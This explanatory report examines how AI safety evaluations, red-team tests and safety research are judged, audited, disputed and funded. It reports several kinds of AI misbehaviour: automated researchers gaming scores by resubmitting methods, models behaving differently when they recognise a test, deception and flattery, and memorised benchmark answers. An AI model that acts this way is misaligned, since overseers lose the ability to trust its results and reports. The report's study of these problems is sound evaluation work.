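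The detection rate is usually the least reliable number in the calculation. The commissioner can estimate it by planting some falsified records, just as it plants faults to test the testers. The rate also varies by trick, since an altered time may be easier to spot than a vague reply marked as useful. A larger penalty would reduce the number of audits needed, but auditors make mistakes, and managers may hesitate to impose a severe one on a colleague.

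### Reviewing and retiring a measure

A measure needs a scheduled check of whether it still works. In 2026 OpenAI audited two coding benchmarks and advised against using either. The first, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems taken from real software, and a model solves a problem if its fix passes hidden tests. OpenAI published it in August 2024 after three experts had checked each problem. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

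According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and serious flaws were found in 59.4% of the problems. Many of the tests required details that the task description didn't mention, such as a particular function name, and so rejected correct repairs. The flawed problems made up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every other problem would have scored about 84%.

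OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. It used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce parts of certain problems or their solutions. Rising scores therefore partly reflected what was in the training data. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

OpenAI then audited the replacement benchmark. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

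The engineers judged only about 66% of the tasks to be sound. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed broken tasks that make up at least 14% of the benchmark. Some of the tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

Both audits could have missed faults. The first covered only problems that a model often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that were too easy to pass. The second looked closely only at the tasks its filter had flagged. OpenAI also has an interest in the result, because tests that reject good work lower its models' scores. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, also reviewed SWE-bench Verified and labels it "Flawed".

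OpenAI would have avoided the embarrassment if it had audited the replacement test before recommending it. A commissioner should also run the old and new tests side by side once, so that later results can still be compared with earlier years.

Age alone is a poor guide to when to retire a test. In the study of 60 benchmarks that Ulurmak and Kurban cite, 54.5% of those more than five years old barely separated the leading models, as did 42.9% of those less than two years old. The commissioner could review its requests after every release, and agree in advance to retire the set if more than 10% of a random sample are flawed.

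### Who may change the criterion

Anyone who can loosen a criterion can always meet it. The debate over Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, is largely about this power. The first version, from 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

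Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. One part makes recommendations for the whole industry, and others cover the company's own safety roadmap, risk reports and external review. According to Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. GovAI describes a collective action problem, in which one careful company gains little safety by stopping if the others carry on. Another reason it gives is that the old rule gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold.

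Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. One critic, commenting on the post on LessWrong, called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive" and said the old text had clearly presented itself as unconditional. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the company has replaced hard limits with arguments that the company itself finds reasonable. But he thinks it was better to break the commitments openly than to break them silently later or change the policy just before a release.

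If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold would halt the company's main business, everyone involved has a reason to find that it hasn't. Removing the halt reduces that pressure, but also gives the threshold much less influence over what the company does. Another solution is to keep the halt and have someone outside the company make the declaration.

Anthropic keeps a public list of its policy's versions, most of them with a marked-up copy showing the changes. Version 3.0 has no such copy, so readers have to compare it with the old policy themselves. By 8 July, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times. Outsiders can therefore see that the criteria have changed and object, but they can't stop the changes.

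In the running example, the test manager could be allowed to tighten the criterion without anyone else's agreement. Raising the limit from 25 requests to 30 would require published reasons and the agreement of a board member whose pay doesn't depend on the release, and the new limit would apply only from the next test. This process is slow, and a badly chosen threshold might delay a good product for months. The company's owners could also abolish the arrangement, unless a contract or a law prevents them. A company can't rewrite a law by itself, and GovAI notes that policies like Anthropic's have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU.

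### Secrecy and openness

Several of these protections depend on keeping requests secret, which makes the test harder to dispute. SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, took its problems from public software, so models could learn the answers during training. But because the problems, tests and reference solutions were available, OpenAI could also show that many of them were faulty. If 30% of the tasks in a secret benchmark were broken, only the people who sell its scores might be able to find out.

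*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of evaluators, including Chatbot Arena and the company Scale AI, that hide some or all of their process. After its first audit, OpenAI nevertheless favours more privately written tests. It also recommends protecting test files with passwords and adding canary strings, which are unusual pieces of text that let developers recognise test material and remove it from their training data, provided they look for the strings.

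The commissioner can keep the requests and marking guide secret and publish the rest of the plan, including the threat model, the counting rule, the pass marks and the judge's error rates. Critics can then dispute most of the test before it begins. There are several ways to let them check the secret part too.

Delayed release means publishing the requests once a new set has replaced them. Outsiders can then look for flaws, but only after the developer has made its decision. Some requests, and most successful replies, may never be safe to publish.

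With a sealed commitment, the commissioner publishes a cryptographic hash of the file of test requests before the test. The hash is a short code, calculated from the file, that changes if anyone alters a single character. When the commissioner later releases the file, anyone can recalculate the code to confirm that the file is the same. The file should include a long random string, or people could guess its contents and check their guesses against the code. The commissioner must also publish only one code, or it could seal several files and later reveal the most convenient. Sealing a file takes almost no effort, but it can only prove that the requests are unchanged, and they may have been bad from the start.

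Trusted reviewers bound by confidentiality can judge the quality of the requests before the test. They are the best option for dangerous material, though the public must rely on their competence and independence.

The commissioner can reduce that reliance by publishing ten of the 50 requests, chosen at random, after the test. If 15 of the 50 were broken, the sample would include at least one broken request 98% of the time. If only two were broken, it would include at least one 36% of the time, but two broken requests would rarely change the verdict. The commissioner would have to replace the ten published requests, but this is a small loss because the developer may already have all 50 in its logs.

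## Judging research whose results are late or hard to see

Random draws and audits can protect a score, but some safety work doesn't produce a meaningful one. In the running example, the 20 testers also spend 200 hours exploring freely, looking for kinds of harm that nobody thought to include in the 50 requests. If they find nothing, they may have looked in the wrong places. If they notice something strange, it could take years to learn whether it matters. Funders of research into new ways AI systems can fail face the same difficulty on a larger scale.

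### Seeing the work and seeing the results

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted government agencies by whether managers can observe what their staff do all day (outputs, in his terms) and what difference it makes (outcomes). The management scholar Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, asked whether an organisation can measure its results and whether it knows which steps lead to them. The answers determine whether it can control people by their results (which Ouchi calls outputs), by their behaviour, or only by shared norms, which he calls "clan" control. The two schemes fit together roughly like this:

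| What managers can judge | Wilson's kind of agency | Ouchi's form of control |
|---|---|---|
| Both the work and its results | Production, such as a tax office | By behaviour or by results, as in the Apollo moon programme |
| The work but not its results | Procedural, such as an army in peacetime | By behaviour, as in a tin-can factory |
| The results but not the work | Craft, such as an army at war | By results, as in a fashion boutique |
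| Neither | Coping, such as a school or a police patrol | By shared norms, as in a research laboratory |

Wilson asks whether managers can see the work, while Ouchi asks whether they would recognise good work if they saw it. This difference matters for AI. Managers can see all of a red team's work, because the logs show every message the testers sent. But nobody can say which messages a tester should send to discover a new kind of fault, so managers can't tell from the logs whether the tester searched well.

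Ouchi thinks managers of the Apollo programme would monitor every step, even though they could judge the programme by whether the capsule returned from the moon, because even one failure would be unacceptable. A developer worried about catastrophic misuse has the same reason not to wait for incidents.

People may take ten to fifty years to appreciate a research laboratory's discovery, and no set of rules leads to one. Managers therefore choose people carefully, rely on their long training, and encourage rituals such as seminars and journal articles. This approach needs little paperwork, but Ouchi warns that such a group, which he calls a clan, can drift far off course before anyone corrects it. The approach also works badly when turnover is high, which is a problem for any fast-growing safety team.

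Ouchi (1980), in *Markets, bureaucracies and clans*, adds that clans, which rely on shared norms, are efficient when performance is ambiguous and people's goals hardly conflict. The goals of a developer and its testers often do conflict, because the developer wants to release a product and the testers are looking for reasons to delay it. Shared norms may be enough to manage a team of researchers who share a goal, but they give an outsider little reason to trust a test that the developer paid for.

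### Which control suits which safety work

Routine benchmark runs resemble the work of Wilson's production agencies. The steps are known in advance, and a second person can repeat a run to check the score. The developer can supervise how the work is done, using a checklist for the model version, the settings and the scoring program, and can repeat a sample of runs. These checks only establish that the score is correct. If the question is whether benchmark runs reduce harm, the developer can't observe the results, and the work is procedural in Wilson's terms.

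Commissioned red teaming is closer to a craft. It is hard to write rules for what a good tester should try next, but the commissioner can check whether other people reproduce the findings and how many planted faults the team finds. It therefore makes sense to judge the team by its results, provided the commissioner doesn't simply pay per finding, which would draw effort away from slower work. If the team reports no faults and nobody planted any, the commissioner can only check whether the testers followed the procedure.

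The search for new failure modes is coping work, meaning that managers can't easily observe either what researchers do or what it achieves. Managers therefore have to rely mainly on the judgment and norms of good researchers, but they can still look for parts of the work to check.

Wilson (1993) gives similar advice about the police in *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*. He argues that city-wide crime rates are a poor measure of police performance because so much else affects them. The usual substitutes, such as response times and arrest rates, measure what the police do and may have no relation to public order. He suggests instead measuring one local problem, such as a bar with frequent fights, before and after the police intervene. The police could count calls for help from that address, pay a resident to record what happens on the street at set times, or survey the neighbours.

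An exploration team could do the same. It will probably never show that it made AI safer, but it may show that it found an unexpected way to produce fake invoices and that the method stopped working after a repair. Critics of small measures say that crime simply moves elsewhere. Wilson replies that much less than all of it usually moves, partly because offenders are tied to places they know. That reply is weaker for AI, because a fraudster can switch to another company's assistant in a minute.

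### A results law meets basic research

In 1993 the US Congress passed the Government Performance and Results Act, which required federal agencies to write five-year plans with yearly goals and report each year on whether they met them. The National Academies' *Evaluating Federal Research Programs* (1999) advised agencies on applying the law to research, shortly before the first reports were due in March 2000.

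The report's committee did not object to yearly targets for applied research. If the Department of Energy wants cheaper solar power, it can measure each year how far its research has cut the cost of solar cells. But researchers who study basic questions often change their goals as they learn, and practical results may take decades. Physicists' work on atoms and molecules in the late 1930s and 1940s eventually led to atomic clocks and satellite navigation, but someone reviewing a single year of that work would have seen no hint of these uses. The committee thought that judging basic research by its short-term relevance would be "extremely destructive to quality work".

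The committee recommended that experts judge basic research by its quality, its relevance to the agency's mission, and whether it is among the best in the world. Peers would judge quality, and people from related fields and potential users of the research would join them in judging relevance. Every few years, an international panel would compare the work with research elsewhere. The committee concluded that experts could also use economic studies, citation counts and patents, but that none of these was as rigorous as expert review.

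The navigation example is a good argument against yearly outcome counts but a weaker one for expert review. The committee says yearly reviews would have shown that the physics was excellent, but that is easy to say of work that later succeeded. Testing whether high marks predict useful results would also require counting the highly rated programmes that led nowhere. The committee did ask agencies to look back periodically over a wide range of old programmes, which could provide that count.

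A safety team can also divide its work into applied and basic research. Building a filter for fraud requests is applied and can have quarterly targets. Research into why a model behaves differently when it recognises a test is more basic, and a quarterly target would mostly encourage the team to promise things it already knew how to do.

### Funders that tolerate early failure

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) examined whether patient funding leads to better research by comparing two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, supports people rather than projects, tolerates early failure and lets scientists change direction. The government's National Institutes of Health usually give shorter grants for work described in advance, and a scientist whose project fails may struggle to renew the grant.

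The comparison covered 73 scientists whom the private institute appointed in the mid-1990s and 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes but had no such appointment. Azoulay and his coauthors gave more weight to prizewinners whose earlier careers most resembled the appointees', then compared how each group's work changed over time. They estimate that the appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. The appointees also published 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than the scientist's least successful earlier work.

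The extra failed papers suggest that the institute did more than pick researchers who would have excelled anyway, because better researchers should have had fewer failures. However, the appointees published more papers of every kind, so the share that failed hardly changed. The share of very highly cited papers rose by roughly two fifths, which is stronger evidence of a real difference.

The institute didn't assign funding at random, and it may have recognised promise that publication records don't show. Its scientists also received more money and prestige, so the study can't isolate the effect of tolerating failure. All of them were already outstanding, and patience might help an average team less. Still, the results make it hard to argue that researchers need short deadlines to be productive. A developer could cheaply apply this by promising its exploration team work on the next two tests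 whatever it finds in the first, as long as the team keeps proper records.

### Inspecting the work

A developer that funds research with late results still needs to know whether the work is competent, and a reviewer can inspect finished work without waiting for those results. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, sets out what people must provide when they submit a new test to the UK's AI Security Institute. The test must score answers automatically, and any special scoring code needs its own tests. The submitter must include a log in which a person or a leading model completes at least one task in each category. They must also run the test on a leading model and read the logs for technical errors that would make the model look less able than it is. A reviewer from the institute checks the submission before accepting it.

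People who disagree about whether a submission meets these rules can check the log. But the rules are undemanding, since one completed task in a category of 100 would satisfy the standard even if the other 99 were impossible. The standard recommends, but doesn't require, asking an expert how they would do the task, although this is one of the best ways to find out whether the test measures anything real. This is probably because a reviewer can check a log in minutes but can't easily check whether a conversation with an expert was useful.

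For the 200 hours of exploration, the developer could write a one-page standard. It would require the tester to record, for each lead, the question, the version of the assistant, every attempt, and the result that would have persuaded the tester to drop the lead. An inspector from outside the team would check ten leads chosen at random. This would catch careless work, but a team could pass every inspection while studying unimportant questions.

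### Strangers and decisions

Other people can also try to reproduce each surprising finding from the report alone, as in the results matrix. Strangers are better for this than colleagues, who may fill gaps in the report from memory. A reasonable criterion would be that strangers reproduce at least eight of ten findings, each within a day. Reproducing a finding shows that the behaviour is real, but not that it could hurt anybody.

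If research changes a decision, that is some evidence that it mattered. Before the research starts, an executive at the developer writes down what the company will do if it learns nothing new, such as releasing an AI assistant with voice calls switched on. Afterwards, anyone can compare that plan with what the company did. Without the note, people tend to misremember having planned to be careful anyway.

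A changed decision is an outcome in the results chain, which testers can influence but not control. It is also a poor target, because an alarming but mistaken finding can stop a release, while a careful search that finds no problems may give no reason to change the plan. The executive should also record which findings would have changed the plan. If none would have, even a well-run exploration could not have affected the decision.

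### Scoring forecasts

Researchers who understand a system should be able to predict some of what it will do, and their predictions can be checked long before their research proves useful. For example, a tester who has found a new fault in the assistant might make three forecasts for the next six months.

| Event | Forecast | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger reproduces the fault in the next version | 0.9 | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
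| Engineers need more than a month to repair it | 0.7 | Yes | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| The same method works on a competitor's assistant | 0.2 | No | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The Brier score is the average of the squared errors, here 0.14/3, or about 0.047. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The score also rewards honesty. If a tester believes an event has probability *q* but announces *p*, the score they should expect is

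*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term doesn't depend on what the tester announces, so the best strategy is to announce *p* = *q*, which makes the first term zero. A tester who believes the probability is 0.7 should expect a score of 0.21 for announcing 0.7 and 0.30 for claiming to be certain.

Three correct forecasts are very little evidence of skill, because a tester guessing the outcomes of three coin tosses would get them all right one time in eight. A fair comparison needs dozens of forecasts from several people on the same questions, or testers will choose easy ones. It also needs a harder baseline than always forecasting 0.5. If past faults have survived into the next version 90% of the time, the tester should be compared with someone who always forecasts 0.9.

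Scored forecasts are least useful for the rare disasters that worry people most. If an event has a 1% probability, the expected Brier score (lower is better) is 0.0099 for someone who forecasts 1% and 0.0100 for someone who says the event is impossible. Telling the two forecasters apart would take a great many forecasts. The developer can instead ask about more common events that would precede a disaster, but then it has to assume that people who predict those well also understand the disaster.

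### One model, two verdicts

Two studies from the summer of 2026 reached very different conclusions about how well AI systems do research. Both mainly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, so much of the difference probably comes from the tasks and how people judged them.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave the model problems that already had tests. They chose ten known failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each, five copies of Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to retrain a small model so that it failed less often. Three to five benchmarks supplied the score:

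gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A method that raised a score from 60% to 80% would close half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which lowers the result when scores are uneven. Closing 90% of the gap on one of two benchmarks and 10% on the other gives √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%, while an ordinary average gives 50%. They also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one benchmark hidden for each failure.

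The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Selected methods also worked on larger models, and they did better than no training in almost all of the simulated conversations, which nobody had used to choose the methods. This is good evidence that the methods did more than fit the benchmarks.

The comparison with people is less convincing. Twenty-eight researchers with AI safety experience spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the automated method was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues say this biases the automated result upwards, and they don't treat the comparison as direct.

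They also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an automated researcher resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Another copy of Opus 4.8 confirmed the suspected cases, so the true rate could be higher if the model tends to miss its own cheating.

In another experiment, a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, trained an early version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had chosen its methods by their scores on that kind of audit, so the 65% is weaker evidence than the results on hidden benchmarks.

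Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, chose problems without a ready-made score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question and write its own paper. An author of each original paper graded the corresponding Opus paper. One of Opus's papers received 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the other received 1 ("strong reject").

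The model did all the engineering without help. It debugged rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a script that reproduced every result. Its code would have passed inspection, and strangers could probably have replicated its results. Its research judgment was much worse. In one paper, it tried a few signals that might warn of a change in the data, found that they failed, and argued that no such signal could work. The reviewer called this "proof by example". The model had also requested comments from AI reviewers, which made many of the same criticisms, but it added caveats instead of starting again. It used less than half its budget for running models.

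The study has limits: it covers only two questions, and its graders were coauthors who had already answered those questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same weaknesses, so a fault peculiar to Opus 4.8 is unlikely to explain the result.

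They also asked twelve collaborators for predictions before sharing any results. The median forecast gave the papers a 30% chance of at least a "weak accept", which didn't happen, and a 60% chance of producing something the original authors found interesting, which did. Treated as one person's forecasts, these have a Brier score of 0.125, which is better than the 0.25 from always saying 0.5 but is based on only two events. Nine of eleven also expected the model to get stuck in errors it couldn't fix. Recording forecasts in advance makes it harder to claim afterwards that the whole result was obvious.

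### What scores and experts miss

The benchmarks in the first study let Chen and colleagues compare hundreds of methods with little effort and check them on hidden tests. A panel of experts could not have read that many proposals as carefully. But like most benchmarks, these cover only failures that are already defined, and Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as a weakness of their approach.

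Experts can notice that a question is trivial or that a conclusion doesn't follow, even if nobody anticipated that mistake, but they can also all make the same mistake. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), worry that automated safety research could look compelling but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems detect. Developers could then become confident in an unsafe system, even if the AI doing the research did not intend to deceive anyone. Adding more reviewers with the same training would not help much.

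The graders in the second study read no paper that deserved to be accepted, so their grades can't show whether they would have recognised a good AI-written one. Kirgis and colleagues make this point about their AI reviewers, which may have been detecting quality or just rejecting everything. A fairly easy check would be to mix in a strong human paper on the same question, rewritten in a similar style, and see whether reviewers rate it higher without knowing who wrote it.

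A sensible developer would use scores for failures it can define and expert judgment for the rest, and would move problems from the second group to the first when it can. Once the exploration team has found a new way to misuse the assistant and people outside the team have reproduced it, someone can write requests that attempt it for the next test. The developer can then check whether the fault has been fixed by running the test instead of asking a panel.

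### Whether expert review protects insiders

Researchers who judge each other's work have reasons to favor friends and distrust newcomers. The National Academies acknowledged complaints about conflicts of interest, lack of independence and elitism, but said careful planning could deal with them. Scientific academies set up the committee that reached this view, which may have inclined it to conclude that scientists should judge science. The panels it recommended, which balance expertise with independence, are also hard to assemble in a small field where the people who know most have often worked together.

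Expert verdicts are inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. At those rates, two panels that each accepted ten of 40 proposals would have about five in common. Random selection would produce an average overlap of 2.5, so the panels' choices would not be purely random, but the outcome for a borderline proposal would depend heavily on luck.

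Having two panels judge the same proposals shows how inconsistent reviewers are, but it doesn't test for favouritism. Inconsistent panels can still be fair, and two panels from the same circle will agree on the same favourites. To look for favouritism, the funder could have one panel judge a sample of proposals with the names removed and compare its verdicts with those of a panel that saw the names. Reviewers in a small field may still guess who wrote what.

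A more practical protection is to bring in people who use the research. For the chat assistant, a bank's fraud investigator may know nothing about training models but can say whether a newly discovered trick would help a criminal. The developer can also publish the reviewers' interests and reasons, as Kirgis and colleagues did, so that rejected researchers can dispute specific points. It can also ask reviewers to forecast which projects will lead to a reproducible finding within two years, then invite back those who predicted well.

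Newcomers still lose out if the panel controls all the money. The developer could set aside a fifth of its exploration budget for proposals on which reviewers strongly disagree, and choose among them by lottery. Two years later, it could compare how many findings independent researchers had reproduced from the lottery projects and from the projects the panel chose. If the lottery projects did about as well, the panel would have trouble justifying its control over the rest of the budget.

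## Settling disputes over results

A release decision needs a single verdict. In the twelve-week test, that verdict could depend on a couple of borderline replies, which the developer and the testers have reasons to judge differently. The commissioner should therefore decide how to handle challenges to the results before testing starts.

### A procedure for challenges

Anyone who can point to a specific error should be able to challenge the result, including the developer, the testers and outsiders who have read the published plan. A commissioner could accept three grounds:

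| Ground | Example | Records that help settle it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong judging | The judge accepted a reply that describes fake invoices but doesn't produce one | The request, the reply and the marking guide | Reviewers regrade the reply |
| Wrong conditions | The test version had a filter that the customers' version lacks | Version numbers and settings | Testers repeat the affected hours |
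| Unrepresentative requests | Four of the 50 requests turn out to be harmless | The requests and the instructions to their authors | Reviewers strike them out and recount |

Challengers have ten working days to object after the commissioner sends out the marks, and the reviewers have ten more to decide. Evidence that somebody altered a record can reopen the case later. The reviewers come from a list that both sides accepted before the test, and none of them marked the original replies or owns shares in the developer. If a record that would settle the matter is missing, whoever had to keep it loses the point, because otherwise a party could benefit from discarding records.

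Striking out requests can cause a dispute. Suppose a tester got 26 of the 50 requests fulfilled, and the reviewers strike out four requests, including three of the 26. The score becomes 23 out of 46. The safeguards would pass because 23 is below the limit of 25, but 23 is also half of the remaining requests, just as 25 was half of the original 50. The plan has to specify whether the limit is a number of requests or a share of them.

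A fail stands while it is being challenged. A pass takes effect only after the deadline for challenges or, if someone challenges it, after the reviewers decide. These rules are cautious because a developer can release an assistant a few weeks late but can't undo the harm from releasing it too early.

### Three contested replies

Suppose the judge credits one tester with 26 fulfilled requests, so the safeguards have failed. The developer contests three of these marks, arguing that the replies were too vague to help a fraudster. It has to win at least two of the challenges, because removing only one mark would leave the tester with 25, which is still a fail.

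Three reviewers separately regrade the contested replies, using the judge's marking guide. The commissioner mixes in nine other replies from the same tester, some that the judge accepted and some that it rejected, so that the reviewers don't know which ones the developer contested. They also don't know the total or the original marks. If the reviewers disagree with many of the judge's marks on the nine other replies too, the marking guide is probably unclear, and they should regrade everything this tester submitted.

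Each reviewer answers "fulfilled", "not fulfilled" or "can't tell". The plan must also specify who bears the burden of proof. If the developer bears it, the reviewers overturn a recorded success only when at least two of them answer "not fulfilled". If the tester bears it, they uphold the success only when at least two answer "fulfilled".

| Contested reply | Reviewers' answers | Burden on the developer | Burden on the tester |
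|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fulfilled, fulfilled, can't tell | Counts | Counts |
| B | Not fulfilled, not fulfilled, fulfilled | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| C | Fulfilled, not fulfilled, can't tell | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Tester's total | | 25, so the safeguards fail | 24, so they pass |

The reviewers gave the same answers in both cases. The burden of proof matters only for reply C, on which they split, but that is enough to change the result from a fail to a pass.

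### Choosing the burden of proof

A simple calculation shows what each rule risks. Suppose a reviewer who reads an adequate reply answers "fulfilled" 70% of the time, "can't tell" 20% of the time and "not fulfilled" 10% of the time, and makes the opposite mistakes equally often with inadequate replies. If the reviewers err independently, these are the chances of a wrong verdict:

| The three contested replies | Correct verdict | Error with the burden on the developer | Error with the burden on the tester |
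|---|---|---|---|
| All adequate | Fail | 0.2% | 12% |
| All inadequate | Pass | 12% | 0.2% |

A commissioner who worries more about releasing a weak assistant than about delaying a sound one should put the burden on the developer.

The plan should also limit each side to a few challenges, because a developer that contests many marks is more likely to get an undeserved pass. If all 26 replies were adequate and the tester bore the burden of proof, a developer that contested every mark would overturn five or six on average and almost always pass. If the developer bore the burden, it would still get an undeserved pass about 16% of the time.

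Testers need the same right to challenge marks as the developer. If only the developer can contest them, regrading can lower the count but never raise it. In the example, a tester who had dropped to 24 would return to 25 by winning a challenge over one rejected reply. The fairest rule is probably that whoever challenges a mark must prove it wrong, since this gives both sides the same reason to leave sound marks alone. The commissioner should also publish the reviewers' answers so readers can see how close the verdict was.

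### Pledges to let evaluators in

A process for settling disputes works only if the reviewers can see the records and somebody can publish the outcome. Outside evaluators usually depend on the developer for both.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, according to Krywko's Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access."

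On 29 September, executives of both companies and of Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a White House accord. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". President Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and doesn't specify how evaluators should work.

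OpenAI's first agreements, which it announced on 16 November, fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

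Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She thinks conversations with employees matter because they reveal what an evaluator has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

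Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often gets to approve the individual assessors. A company has good reason to screen people who will see its secrets, but screening also lets it keep out awkward critics. Transluce has promised to report what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. This lets readers see where access was limited, though it doesn't remove those limits.

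Evaluators also need enough time. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the industry group AI Evaluator Forum, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to five days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release but got four, according to a SecureBio disclosure reported by NPR.

### The right to publish

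Anthropic's Amodei wanted evaluators to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed that they should have editorial independence. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals.

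Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew could decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it only wanted to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

The November terms are close to what OpenAI described. Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), rule out redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable. However, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce controls its own report but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because outsiders have few other ways to learn about those models.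 A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings.

Transluce's agreement also has a procedure for disputes about access, redactions and other conditions. These disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the same board committee, which Transluce can also approach directly. This is better than having no procedure, but every stage is within OpenAI or its foundation, whereas both sides would choose the reviewers in the twelve-week test.

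*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends letting developers correct factual errors without giving them undue influence over the conclusions. To help readers tell corrections from undue influence, an evaluator could publish each change the developer requested and its own response, except where this would reveal a secret.

### Who pays

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work directly. Accenture also has a joint business group with Anthropic, so an unfavourable report could endanger that business as well as the evaluation contract. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they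 assess.

An evaluator that refuses payment from a developer can still depend on it in other ways. Transluce accepts no fee from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR has disclosed that access to unreleased models and free use of AI products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with developers.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests a common fund that would choose and pay the evaluators. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. Evaluators would also rotate between companies after a set period. The paper cites the case of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while serving as its auditor.

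A common fund would stop a developer from punishing an evaluator by hiring someone else, though developers could still threaten to leave the fund unless a law required them to pay. Anthropic also thinks funding for evaluators should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

### The dismissed researchers

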